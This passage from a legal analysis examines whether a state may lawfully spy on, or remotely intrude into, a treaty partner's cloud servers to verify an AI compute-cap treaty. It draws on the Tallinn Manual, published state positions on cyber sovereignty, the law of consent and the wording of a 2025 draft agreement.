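Baker (2003), in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, starts from the function that spying serves. He accepts that international law neither endorses nor prohibits it, and argues that states preserve it as a tool for cooperation, because they will promise more if they can check whether others keep their promises. Combined with Lubin's account of why states may spy, this yields the following argument:

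1. An arms treaty protects its parties only if they can discover a serious breach in time to respond.
2. The checks that the parties agreed on will sometimes find the breach too late or miss it.
3. Espionage can fill the gap, which makes states willing to sign treaties that they would otherwise refuse.
4. International law permits what a state needs to do for a purpose that the law itself supports.
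5. A state may therefore spy on a treaty partner to check compliance.

States sometimes accept treaties without being able to detect breaches. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, yet the Soviet Union and the United States both joined it. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons program in violation of it, which supports the premise that undetected breaches make a treaty less protective. The premise is most convincing where a single breach could give one side a decisive advantage.

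Gaps in the agreed checks are harder to use as a justification for spying, because the parties may have left them on purpose. If state A signs an AI treaty with state B that gives A no access to cloud records, B can say that A accepted the risk. B has no legitimate interest in hiding a breach, but it does have one in protecting the other material on the cloud servers, and A cannot find evidence of a breach without entering the system that holds both.

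Whether espionage makes treaties easier to sign is an empirical question. Lubin's best example is the nuclear archive that Israeli agents removed from Tehran in 2018, which held 55,000 printed pages and 183 compact discs. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the powers that had negotiated with Iran welcomed the chance to examine the material, and Lubin notes that not even Iran challenged the legality of the operation. Stolen documents can clearly help to judge compliance. But Iran had dismissed Israel's presentation of the archive as staged, so it could not easily complain that the archive had been stolen, and inspectors who read a stolen document have not approved the theft. Espionage can also discourage cooperation, because a government that expects its treaty partner to break into its networks may decide not to sign.

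The argument depends most on the inference that states may spy because they need to. Baker argues that the right of self-defense would mean little if states could not learn of an attack in advance. Lubin adds that the laws of war require commanders to verify their targets, which they cannot do without intelligence gathered in peacetime. Both show that states need intelligence, but needing evidence does not entitle anyone to take it. A police officer who needs evidence to solve a crime may still need a warrant. Forcese also finds it hard to derive a right to spy from self-defense before an attack is imminent, and a training run forbidden by treaty is not an armed attack.

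The ICJ faced a similar argument in its first contentious case. In 1946 mines in the Corfu Channel damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. The Royal Navy then swept the channel without Albania's consent, and Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible for the explosions but also held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. It held that when proof lies in territory that another state exclusively controls, the injured state may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Sending in a fleet of minesweepers is a much greater intrusion than copying a spreadsheet, but the judgment is still hard to reconcile with a rule that the need for evidence justifies entry.

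Lubin would avoid part of this problem by making purpose the test of legality. A's operation would probably pass, because Lubin lists arms control among the legitimate reasons for spying. But B sees only an intruder in the cloud company's network. Lubin concedes that others may have to infer a state's intentions, and that the accuser must prove an abuse. A could therefore cite the treaty whenever B caught it, whatever A had been looking for.

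### What the verification clauses prove

Some writers think that treaties have already recognized a right to spy, at least for verification. According to University of Michigan Law School's *5Qs*, the law professor Steven Ratner holds that international law explicitly allows some spying, including to check that states are obeying treaties. Lubin describes the 1972 agreements as a framework for reciprocal spying.

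The 1972 non-interference clauses do not show that spying was unlawful before. Negotiators could have needed them even if states already had a liberty to spy, because each state could still have blinded the other's satellites without doing wrong. A promise of non-interference would change that. Chesterman makes this point in Hohfeld's terms, saying that the clauses gave each side a claim-right to collect information on compliance.

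The clause's requirement to act consistently with international law is better evidence against a general right to spy, because it would have excluded nothing if every kind of spying had been lawful. A defender of espionage could reasonably reply that it excluded only certain methods, such as flights through the other side's airspace, but would then have to give up the general right and justify each method separately. Baker, who is sympathetic to espionage, separates it from technical monitoring and writes that none of the arms control agreements "specifically legitimizes espionage".

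Lubin's other main example, the Treaty on Open Skies of 1992, has the further problem that it does not fit the article's own definition of intelligence operations, which take place without the target's knowledge or consent. The treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, which Lubin calls an affirmative right to spy, but each state had consented to the flights and knew when they were coming. States needed a treaty for these flights because entering another country's airspace without permission is unlawful. The treaty therefore shows that states can agree to intrusive observation, but it does not support a right to conduct it without agreement.

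### Spying on a treaty partner: Timor-Leste v. Australia

In 2004 Australia and Timor-Leste were negotiating over gas under the sea between them. According to Lubin, four Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers helping to renovate government offices in Timor-Leste and planted listening devices in the rooms of the prime minister and cabinet. The two countries signed a treaty on the resources in 2006. After learning of the bugging, Timor-Leste began arbitration in 2013 to have the treaty declared invalid. That December, Australian security officers seized documents and data from the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's lawyers.

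Timor-Leste took the seizure to the ICJ, which ordered provisional measures in March 2014 requiring Australia to keep the material sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers about the arbitration or future negotiations over the maritime boundary. The court found it plausible that a state has a right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers about such matters, and said this right might derive from the sovereign equality of states. It never decided whether the bugging was lawful. Australia later returned the documents, Timor-Leste dropped the case, and the two countries signed a new boundary treaty in 2018.

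The case is awkward for anyone who thinks states may spy freely. The bugging is clearly unlawful under Wright's theory, and also under a test based on method, because Australian agents worked secretly inside another country. Under a strict reading of *Lotus* in favor of freedom, it would be lawful unless Timor-Leste could find a specific prohibition. Lubin condemns it as an abuse of the liberty to spy, since Australia was seeking an economic advantage over a much poorer neighbor. But Australia could have argued that energy supplies affect its security, and Lubin's account of national security leaves a large gray area for economic interests.

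It also exposes a weakness in A's plan. An intruder looking for job records to judge B's compliance could also come across B's legal advice or its instructions for the next round of talks. Reading those would give A the kind of advantage that Australia sought. Australia had seized the documents on its own soil, so the 2014 order suggests that such files may be protected wherever they are. If B's lawyers kept their files with a cloud company in A, A would not necessarily be free to read them. The order was only provisional and treated the right as plausible, not established, but it gives A good reason to leave those files alone.

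### The spy's own liability

Even if A breaks no rule of international law by spying on B, B may put the officer who does the spying on trial. A's liberty to spy means only that B cannot hold A responsible for a wrong, so B need not exempt A's officers from its criminal law. Lubin counts prosecution among the responses the target remains free to choose.

The law of war has long allowed a government to send spies in wartime and the enemy to punish those it catches, who do not have the rights of prisoners of war. In peacetime the penalties can be just as severe. Demarest cites the Soviet law at issue in the 1960 trial of Francis Gary Powers, the captured U-2 pilot. Under that law, a foreign spy could receive seven to fifteen years in prison or death. American law also allows the death penalty for some forms of passing defense information to a foreign government.

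The main exception is accredited diplomats, whom the host country can expel but cannot prosecute while their immunity lasts. Forcese writes that other agents are personally liable under the law of the state in which they spy. An officer of A who works from inside A is out of reach of B's police but could be arrested on a later trip abroad. To protect verification staff, A and B would have to promise not to prosecute them. C, where some of the servers are, would not be bound by that promise and could bring charges under its own law.

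## Does a remote intrusion violate sovereignty?

If international law neither allows nor forbids espionage as such, the legality of A's plan depends on whether a remote intrusion violates B's territorial sovereignty. If it does, the non-interference clause does not protect the intrusion. No international court has decided the question, so lawyers rely on a study by independent experts and on papers in which governments explain how they read the law.

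### Two rules in the Tallinn Manual

The study is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, sponsored by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research center in Estonia. Nineteen specialists in international law wrote it, according to CCDCOE's web page *Tallinn Manual*. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, directed the project. The first edition, in 2013, covered cyber operations in war, and the 2017 edition added those in peacetime.

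The manual is not legally binding. Jensen, one of the experts, explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that every expert had to agree to each rule, while the commentary records their disagreements. More than fifty governments, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, reviewed the draft, but the experts did not have to accept their comments. The experts meant to describe the law as it stood in June 2016, before most governments had published detailed views on it.

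Rule 4 forbids states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. According to the commentary, an operation can do this either by infringing the target's territorial integrity or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong only to a government, such as running elections or collecting taxes.

The experts judged whether a remote operation violates territorial integrity by its effects. Most of them thought that causing physical damage violates sovereignty. They also agreed that disabling equipment sometimes does, but not on how much loss of function is enough. They were divided on operations below that level, such as altering stored data, planting malware or installing a back door. A majority took a stricter view of cyber espionage by a state's agent who is physically inside the target country, which they thought violates sovereignty.

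Rule 32 deals with spying directly. As worded in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, it provides that such spying does not "per se violate international law", but "the method by which it is carried out might do so". Most of the experts thought that an operation that breaks another rule is still unlawful when its purpose is espionage. A minority thought that espionage creates an exception for certain operations that would otherwise be illegal. On the majority's reading, A still needs to determine under Rule 4 whether copying files remotely infringes territorial integrity.

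In the commentary to Rule 32, a majority of the experts held that remotely copying data breaks no rule, however serious the loss. A few thought the consequences could be severe enough to violate sovereignty, as with the theft of nuclear launch codes. Copying job records would have far less severe consequences. Copying the weights of a frontier model might be serious enough, so A would have a weaker case with these few experts if it did so.

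### Three views of sovereignty

Governments have since divided along lines that the manual only partly anticipated. Their published positions fit, with some forcing, into three views:

1. On the principle view, sovereignty is a background principle that underlies other rules, mainly the bans on the use of force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. A remote intrusion is unlawful only if it breaks one of those rules.
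2. On the threshold view, sovereignty is itself a rule, but a remote intrusion breaks it only by causing more than negligible effects in the target state or by interfering with its governmental functions.
3. On the entry view, sovereignty is a rule, and a state breaks it by any unauthorized entry into systems on another state's territory, even if the entry harms nothing.

The United Kingdom is the only government that clearly holds the principle view. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that he was "not persuaded" that a specific rule for cyber activity could be derived from the general idea of sovereignty. The government repeated this position in 2021 and 2022, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, which collects official statements from dozens of states. When NATO described sovereignty as a rule in its 2020 doctrine on cyber operations, Britain added a reservation.

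Canada and Germany hold the threshold view. Germany wrote in 2021 that negligible physical effects and minor functional impairments do not by themselves violate territorial sovereignty. Canada wrote in 2022 that a state does not violate sovereignty merely by acting remotely on or through infrastructure in another country, and that cyber espionage does not breach sovereignty. New Zealand also excluded "pure espionage activity" in 2020, and the Czech Republic adopted a test of significant harmful effects in 2024. The Netherlands endorses Rule 4 but says the rule's exact boundaries are unsettled.

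The African Union (AU) stated the entry view most clearly, in its common position of January 2024. It said that "any unauthorized access by a State into the ICT infrastructure" (information and communications technology) on foreign territory is unlawful, and it rejected any threshold of harm. The passage does not mention espionage, but A cannot copy B's job records without such access. The AU also objected on political grounds that a threshold would favor the states with the best hackers. It borrowed this point from the Corfu Channel judgment, in which the ICJ warned that a right to intervene for evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states.

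France and Iran are usually counted among the states that hold that a remote intrusion violates sovereignty, but their wording is less firm. France's armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that any unauthorized penetration of French systems by a state "may constitute, at the least, a breach of sovereignty". Iran's General Staff wrote in 2020 that "unlawful intrusion" into public or private systems may violate sovereignty, which leaves open what makes an intrusion unlawful. Brazil's 2021 statement goes further in one respect, treating any interception of telecommunications as a violation of sovereignty.

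The US position is harder to classify. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, rejected any absolute ban on remote operations against computers abroad, and thought this clearest for operations with little or no effect. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel saw no rule that every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace is unlawful, which is consistent with both the principle view and the threshold view. In 2021 the United States added that an operation short of force or intervention could still violate international law "in certain circumstances", which fits the threshold view better. Under all of these statements, A's copying of job records would not be automatically unlawful.

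### What China and Russia think

Neither China nor Russia has said plainly whether remote espionage violates sovereignty. In *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, Terry infers from their refusal to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime that both hold the entry view. In certain circumstances, the treaty lets one member access computer data in another without that member's consent, and both governments objected that this provision violates sovereignty.

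The inference is reasonable but indirect. The provision requires consent from someone with lawful authority to disclose the data, so a government that objects even to this would presumably object more strongly to secret copying. But a government can refuse to approve foreign access in a treaty without declaring secret spying illegal. Both countries also spy on a large scale. This doesn't prove that they consider spying lawful, but it makes their objection to the convention weak evidence of whether they think their own intelligence services act lawfully.

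There is better evidence of China's position in a December 2021 paper on sovereignty in cyberspace. It lists acts that may violate sovereignty, including "unauthorized penetration into the network systems" of another state, "causing disruption or damage" to infrastructure, and undermining exclusive sovereign rights. If these are separate items, China holds the entry view. But in the English text, "causing disruption or damage" could also describe the effect that the penetration must have, which would put China closer to the threshold view. The first reading seems more natural, especially since China's negotiators had called the use of national technical means outside a state's own jurisdiction unacceptable during the test ban talks, but it is still an interpretation of one sentence. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital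 Intelligent Age* (2026) calls for respect for "digital sovereignty" and opposes sabotage of critical infrastructure, but does not mention espionage.

### The case against a threshold

Terry, a German law professor, argues that the threshold has no basis in the general law. He builds on a 2021 article in which Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, defended what he called pure sovereignty. Both start from the *Lotus* passage that bars a state from exercising its power on foreign territory without a rule permitting it. According to Terry, Heller insists that this is a general rule, so it applies to new technology automatically. The ICJ reasoned similarly in 1996 when it applied the older laws of war to nuclear weapons. States may create a special exception for cyber espionage, but until they do, the general rule governs it.

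Terry then argues that the general rule has never required harm. A foreign aircraft that crosses a country without permission violates its sovereignty even if nobody notices. American officials condemned the Chinese balloon of 2023 as such a violation without alleging any damage. Police who investigate in another country without its consent also violate its sovereignty, even if they only ask questions. Terry sees no reason why an intrusion into a server should have to cause harm to be unlawful when these acts do not.

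He still has to show that the intrusion takes place in B. He argues that it does because the server is there, and that the officer's distance from the server is irrelevant. He adds that copying such data is a governmental act, because B's own authorities would often need a court order to obtain it. This supports the comparison with a search, but less strongly than he suggests. Criminals also break into cloud companies, so governments are not the only ones who do this. The court order requirement mainly shows that B's law protects its people from B's government.

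Defenders of the exception would have to find it in customary international law, but Terry points out that some of the most active cyber powers and many vulnerable states reject the threshold. He gives particular weight to the African Union, which has 55 members.

That number needs some care, because the AU's Peace and Security Council adopted the common position and several members are still working out their own views. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Nigeria presented the position on behalf of the African Group but added that each state keeps the right to set out its own legal views. South Africa described its national position as still developing, and Mauritius was seeking approval for one. The common position remains strong evidence that a special exception for cyber espionage has not won general acceptance. The evidence would be stronger if many of the 55 members repeated the paragraph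 on unauthorized access in their own papers.

### What defenders of a threshold reply

Like Terry and unlike Britain, Schmitt holds that sovereignty is a binding rule, as he argued with Liis Vihul in 2017. But the manual he directed distinguishes an agent's presence in B from an act that A performs remotely, and applies a test of effects to the remote act. At the manual's American launch, Jensen asked Schmitt which part was most likely to change within five years. Schmitt chose sovereignty, because states would need to clarify their positions. States have since published views, which can shift the threshold because it depends on what states accept.

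Canada's position gives Terry's critics the legal argument they need. Canada holds that acts with negligible effects do not violate territorial sovereignty, whether or not they are cyber acts, so the threshold is not a special exception for computers. It also denies that causing effects in another country amounts to being there. If Canada is right, the overflight comparison fails, because an aircraft is physically inside the territory and A's officer is not. Radio waves or smoke crossing a border would be a better comparison, and nobody treats trivial amounts of either as unlawful entry.

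Unlike radio waves or smoke, A's commands make B's machine do something its owner has refused to allow, such as opening files. The Czech Republic gives another harmless example, that of an investigator reading a public website hosted abroad, but the website's owner has invited visitors. Terry can accept both examples and still object to unauthorized entry.

Another reply is that overflight is a special case. Jensen thinks that states apply sovereignty differently on land, at sea, in the air and in space, according to their practical needs. He cites a 1999 Pentagon study of how the rules for air and space diverged. Aircraft spied on armies and bombed cities during the First World War, while aviation was still developing, and states responded by closing their airspace. The first satellites looked like harmless scientific instruments, and no country could have stopped them anyway, so states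 left orbit open. If the rule for aircraft reflects the history of aircraft, lawyers cannot simply transfer it to servers. Israel likewise warned at the UN in July 2026 against presuming that rules from physical domains apply to cyberspace.

This considerably weakens the analogies to overflight and the balloon. The US government condemned the balloon but maintains that remote intrusions are not unlawful in themselves, so it evidently does not think that objecting to the first commits it to objecting to the second. Jensen's argument shows that states may make a separate rule for cyberspace, but it leaves open whether they have made one, so it does not establish a threshold. Terry's example of police working abroad also still holds, because it concerns governmental power on the ground and does not depend on aviation law.

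Defenders of a threshold can also point to what states do. Egan argued that there is no general ban on intelligence collection, since nearly every state does it, though he warned that a particular operation might still break some rule. States also rarely invoke sovereignty when they catch an intruder, but *The Sound of Silence* (Sander 2019) shows that little can be inferred from this. The United States blamed North Korea for the destructive 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and six governments blamed it for the 2017 WannaCry attack, which encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of computers. The accusers did not specify a rule of international law that North Korea had broken in either case. If governments stay vague about destructive attacks, their vagueness about spying does little to show that they consider it lawful. Brazil has stated outright that failing to protest is not consent.

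The entry view fits the existing general rule better, and the threshold view fits what the larger Western powers do and are willing to defend. Neither has enough support to count as settled custom. A could credibly argue that copying the job records is lawful, but it could not expect B to agree.

### A ladder of five acts

In the mildest version of A's plan, the cloud company sends backup copies of its job records to C over a cable that crosses A, and A reads them on its own soil. A might instead enter the network in B and copy the records there. It might also leave itself a way back in, alter the company's logs to hide the intrusion, or cause an outage by mistake. The table shows whether each act violates B's sovereignty on each view. The effects on customers and on C raise separate questions.

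| A's act | Principle view | Threshold view | Entry view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data in transit outside B | No | No | Probably not, though Brazil's wording may cover it |
| Copying job records on a server in B | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Leaving lasting access | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Altering logs to stay hidden | No, unless it serves to coerce B | Disputed, and more likely than for lasting access | Yes |
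| Causing an outage | No, unless it amounts to coercion or force | Yes, if the effects are significant | Yes |

In the first row, the location of the data matters. Terry's argument and the AU's text both concern infrastructure on the target's territory, but A's tap is on A's territory. Austria also wrote in 2024 that merely sending data packets through another country's networks does not violate that country's sovereignty. That statement protects the sender but does not settle whether others may read the data in transit. If A tapped the cable in a fourth country without permission, that country would have its own complaint on the entry view.

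Views differ most on copying the records, which even some supporters of a threshold do not excuse. Austria holds that cyber espionage, including industrial espionage against companies, may violate sovereignty. Costa Rica holds that it may do so in some circumstances, because a defender often cannot tell data gathering from preparation for interference.

Verification raises a problem that ordinary spying does not. States that accept a threshold usually also forbid one state to take over another's governmental functions, and some of them consider this a violation even without damage. If B has promised to cap training runs, B's own authorities would normally check whether a private laboratory complies, but A would be gathering evidence of that compliance on B's territory. New Zealand's paper includes official investigations among the acts a state may not carry out on foreign soil, although it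 discusses them as physical acts. A can answer that it compels nobody and uses its findings only to make its own decisions about the treaty. Canada would probably accept that, since it denies that remote activities with negligible effects amount to law enforcement abroad. This answer becomes weaker the more A's findings are used to punish the laboratory.

The *Tallinn* experts disagreed about whether lasting access violates sovereignty. Costa Rica regards malware in a system as a latent threat to it. Canada would probably disregard an intrusion that required the victim only to reboot machines or reinstall an operating system. Austria gives the example of a state that spies on a foreign ministry. The ministry discovers the breach, shuts its system down completely and works on a temporary replacement while technicians clean it. Austria classes the operation as a violation of sovereignty. On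 that reasoning, A's quiet intrusion could become unlawful because B found it and responded thoroughly. Canada also counts unintended consequences. On this approach, A would have to know in advance how B would react to know whether its plan was lawful.

When A alters the logs, it commits a cyber attack in the sense used here, because it intends to change data, even if its larger purpose is still to spy. Denmark and Sweden both accept that altering data can violate sovereignty without physical damage, and Sweden expressly includes private systems. Changing a few log entries might still count as negligible. It is a particularly bad choice for a treaty, though, because those logs may be the evidence B would later use to prove its compliance.

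In the last row, A's tools crash the cloud company's servers by accident. A has not tried to coerce B, so the crash is not a prohibited intervention. On the principle view, as Britain reads it, B also has no claim based on sovereignty unless the crash amounts to a use of force. On the threshold view, the result depends on scale. The Czech Republic's example of a clear violation is a severe power cut affecting thousands of households, and Canada's is an interruption of health care that puts patients at risk. An hour's delay in the laboratory's work would fall well short of either.

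### Positions since 2025 and the UN talks

More governments have published their views since 2025, but few have said directly whether remote espionage violates sovereignty. South Korea presented its paper at the UN on 7 July 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Government of Republic of Korea Announces its Position* (2025). Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand published its first position that month, affirming that sovereignty applies in full to what states do in cyberspace, and also mentions a paper from New Zealand. Thailand's statement is compatible with both the threshold view and the entry view. The Asan Institute, a South Korean research center, found that governments publishing papers by July 2025 had likewise mostly affirmed broad categories of law and kept their options open on concrete cases.

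Belgium followed later in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press summary of a CCDCOE survey. By early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had a position, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration of November 2024. The survey found that most allies treat sovereignty as a rule and would not regard negligible effects as a breach. B is therefore most likely to agree that an intrusion with negligible effects does not violate its sovereignty if it is a NATO member, but A would then have less need to spy on it.

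The manual is being revised. The CCDCOE invited outside experts to comment on a *Tallinn Manual 3.0* in light of newer state practice, and Schmitt is directing that project as well, according to the University of Reading. In June 2025, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced a contribution on settling disputes peacefully, but did not name the edition. The new experts will have many more official statements to work from than their predecessors had in 2016, including the AU's rejection of a threshold, so they could hardly describe the threshold as uncontested.

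At the UN, groups of government experts agreed in 2013 and 2015 that sovereignty, and the norms and principles that flow from it, apply to states' use of information technology. They did not specify what violates it. A working group open to all members continued the discussion until July 2025, when a permanent Global Mechanism took over. The issue was still far from resolved at the Mechanism's first substantive session in July 2026. The UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records a joint statement by 33 states that placed sovereignty and non-intervention first among five areas for further discussion. France, Brazil, Germany and Canada all joined the statement, so governments that read the rule quite differently agree that its application is still open.

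The EU told the same meeting that over 100 states now have a published position, individually or through a regional body. Governments disagreed about what to do next. China, Russia and Iran want a new binding treaty, Britain wants more detail on how existing rules apply, and South Korea and Israel see no need for new rules. None of the three states asking for a treaty said at the session whether espionage by remote intrusion is lawful. If A and B were the United States and China, both could sign a clause with the 1972 wording, with the United States reading it as permitting covert access to the job records and China, quite possibly, reading it as forbidding that.

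## Could a treaty make intrusion lawful?

States can use a treaty to settle questions that general law leaves open. If B permits A to enter the cloud company's network, A does not violate B's sovereignty under any of the three views, because a sovereign state may let others in. B could give that permission in the AI treaty itself, but the permission would have to be clear enough to satisfy the law of state responsibility.

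### What counts as consent

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the main statement of that law in 2001, as a set of articles with a commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often use them as a guide to customary law. Under Article 20, a state that validly consents to another state's act cannot treat the act as a wrong, as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. The commentary describes such consent as a daily occurrence and gives as examples aircraft crossing foreign airspace and officials conducting inquiries abroad.

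The consent must come before or during the act. If B forgives A afterward, B gives up its claim but has not authorized the intrusion. B must also consent without coercion, fraud or bribery. And B must actually express its consent, so A cannot rely on a belief that B would have agreed if asked. Nor can A argue that B, by accepting the cap, also accepted whatever A needs to do to check it.

A state can express consent through conduct. In 1910 an Indian prisoner named Savarkar escaped from a British ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British recapture him. An arbitral tribunal held that France had implicitly consented to the arrest. But the person who consents must have the authority to do so, and the authority required depends on what the state is giving up. The Commission contrasts consent to a search of embassy premises with consent to a foreign military base. If the head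 of B's intelligence service privately told A's that some intrusion was to be expected, B's government could later deny that the country had agreed to anything. A ratified treaty would avoid that dispute.

Consent to one act does not extend to a more intrusive one. A state that lets foreign commercial aircraft cross its territory has not consented to flights carrying troops. B could accept satellite photography without accepting entry into a server, or let A read job records without letting it read B's negotiating instructions. The Commission places the burden of justification on the state that relies on consent, so A would have to show that B had agreed and that A had stayed within the agreement. A's intelligence service might have to reveal what it did to defend it.

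### Would the 1972 wording be enough?

Suppose A and B copy the ABM Treaty's verification article into their agreement, replace missile defenses with training runs, and sign it in 2027. A court would apply Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to decide whether B has consented to intrusion. It would start from the ordinary meaning of the agreement's words, read in context and in light of its purpose. It would also consider how the parties had applied the agreement and what other rules bound them, and it could consult the negotiating record if the meaning remained unclear. The United States has never ratified the convention, but that would matter little. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice treated the same rules as customary law and applied them to Nicaragua, which had not joined the convention either.

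A's best argument also comes from that judgment. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua thought the words covered only goods for sale, while Costa Rica thought they meant "for the purposes of commerce", which would include carrying tourists. Nicaragua also asked the court to read the right narrowly because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. The court refused. It agreed that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed, but held that a limit written into a treaty must be interpreted like any other provision.

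The court then gave "commerce" its modern meaning, which includes passengers. According to *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the court did so because the parties had used a generic term and created a perpetual regime. A could argue that "technical means" is equally generic, that an AI treaty of unlimited duration needs to keep up with technology, and that a clause limited to satellites could hardly verify a cap on training runs.

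But for a treaty signed in 2027, A would not need to argue that the meaning had evolved. Every negotiator would already know about network intrusion, so a court would ask what the parties meant in 2027. If neither government had mentioned intrusion, A would struggle to show that B had clearly agreed to it.

A wider meaning of "technical means" would not be enough to make intrusion lawful either. "Generally recognized principles of international law" is also a generic term, and presumably refers to the law in force whenever a party uses its technical means. Even if "technical means" came to include intrusion, A's intrusion would still have to comply with the law at that time, including its rules on sovereignty. If customary international law came to accept remote copying, the old wording would protect it, but A would then not need B's consent to make it lawful.

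The treaty's purpose does not save the argument, because a clause limited to lawful methods would still protect the satellites that locate data centers and the infrared sensors that show whether they are running. Later practice is also unlikely to help A. Moscow and Washington each knew about the other's satellites, so their silence could become acceptance, but B cannot accept an intrusion it has not discovered. If B repeatedly caught A and said nothing, A would have a better case, although governments often stay silent about intrusions for reasons unrelated to law.

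### The 2025 draft agreement

The draft treaty that lists "cyber" among national technical means comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is an appendix to a November 2025 report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the cap in the example of A and B, and would require approval for runs above 10^22. The institute's researchers annotate each article and present the text as an illustration for governments to negotiate over.

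Article II defines national technical means as including "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification consistent with the agreement. Article X adopts the verification language of the 1972 ABM Treaty almost unchanged, including the condition that parties use these means in a manner consistent with international law. The draft therefore counts some cyber methods as national technical means but does not specify which ones. Because it keeps the ABM Treaty's condition, it does not make any of them lawful.

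A would argue that "cyber" in a list of intelligence capabilities naturally means getting into networks, and that courts try not to read a treaty in a way that leaves a word without effect. Article X supports this argument. It requires parties to verify with their own capabilities, "including intelligence community resources", and provides for independent verification efforts by the United States and China, built on their intelligence services.

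B can reply that the definition ends with "other remote-sensing capabilities", which suggests that the cyber methods it covers also work by sensing from a distance. B can add that Scher and colleagues, in their notes on Article X, describe national technical means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, without mentioning cyber. B can also argue that the word "cyber" would still have some meaning without intrusion, since it could cover studying public websites or data passing through A's own territory.

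Other articles also favor B. Article IV forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training facility and requires that access to training data be supervised and logged. It would be odd if A's intelligence service could lawfully copy a file that A's inspectors may not remove. Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging AI development by cyber operations. A party may take them as a last resort, on credible evidence of a forbidden project, and the others promise not to retaliate against measured actions. The researchers evidently knew how to permit hostile cyber operations explicitly, but Article X contains no comparable promise about espionage.

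B has the better legal argument, although the researchers may well have expected intelligence services to break into networks. If consent must be clearly established, one word in a definition is weak evidence of it, especially when the operative article repeats the condition about international law.

The ambiguity matters because the draft lets the United States and China each block inspections on their own territory. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the agreement's Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, and inspectors may make up to 20 such visits a year in each country. But the council decides by consensus, and those two countries are its initial members. Neither can veto the other's independent intelligence effort. If an American agency suspected a forbidden run in China and China refused an inspection, the meaning of "cyber" could determine whether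 the agency had any lawful way to investigate the site.

### Four ways to write the clause

A and B could avoid this uncertainty by stating their intentions. The table gives a sample sentence for each of four approaches and applies it to A's plan to copy job records from the server in B.

| Approach | Sample wording | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "Each Party shall use its national technical means consistently with international law." | Lawful on the principle view and usually on the threshold view, unlawful on the entry view |
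| Express exclusion | "National technical means do not include entering a computer system in another Party's territory without that Party's permission." | No treaty protection; lawfulness depends on the same three views |
| Express inclusion | "Each Party consents to the other's entry into computer systems on its territory to verify compliance with this Treaty." | Lawful toward B |
| Inclusion with conditions | "Each Party consents to the other's entry into the systems listed in Annex 1, solely to read records of computation, provided that the other copies no model weights and alters no data." | Lawful toward B if the annex lists the server and A meets the conditions |

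Silence is the easiest option to negotiate because each government can keep its own reading of the treaty. But the disagreement may not surface until B catches A, which is the worst time to discover it. Navarrete and Buchan also argue, in *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, that custom has created no exceptions for peacetime espionage that would otherwise break a rule. If they are right and the entry view is correct, the clause gives A no protection.

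An express exclusion would end the argument about the clause. Russia wanted a similar exclusion for intercepts and human sources in the test ban talks. But excluding intrusion from a definition does not prohibit it. A could still claim that copying the records was lawful under general law, even without the treaty's protection. To prohibit intrusion, the parties would need another sentence, such as "No Party shall enter computer systems in another Party's territory without permission." If B caught A, it would then have a clear claim for breach of treaty, whether or not the intrusion also violated B's sovereignty. In exchange, A would presumably want better inspections.

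Expressly permitting intrusion in the treaty gives A the strongest legal position, but B would have to accept a great deal. The clause would allow intrusion "to verify compliance", and B cannot tell an intruder's purpose from what it sees inside the cloud company's network. A could say that it needed the training code to check the size of a run, or even the weights to check the size of a model. B also could not withdraw its consent without leaving the treaty, which requires twelve months' notice under the institute's draft. B would gain the same rights over A's laboratories, which might discourage A from proposing the clause.

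The fourth wording comes closest to what A says it wants, but each of its conditions raises a drafting problem. If the annex names individual servers, a laboratory that plans to cheat will use others. The parties could instead list a category, such as any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, the threshold for monitoring in the institute's draft. That would cover secret clusters, but also the computers of B's armed forces and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues expect such bodies to resist even the draft's official monitoring, which is partly why they allow that monitoring to vary between sites.

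The ban on altering data needs an exception for log entries, because even a visitor who only reads data will normally create them, and a strict ban would make almost every visit a breach. A would still have to leave those entries in place, which would make its visits easier for B to discover. A therefore probably could not both comply with the treaty and hide its visits thoroughly.

B would also find it hard to confirm that A had taken no weights. The size of the transfer would help a little, because a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, while job records are normally far smaller. But B would be looking for the transfer in logs that A had been able to access.

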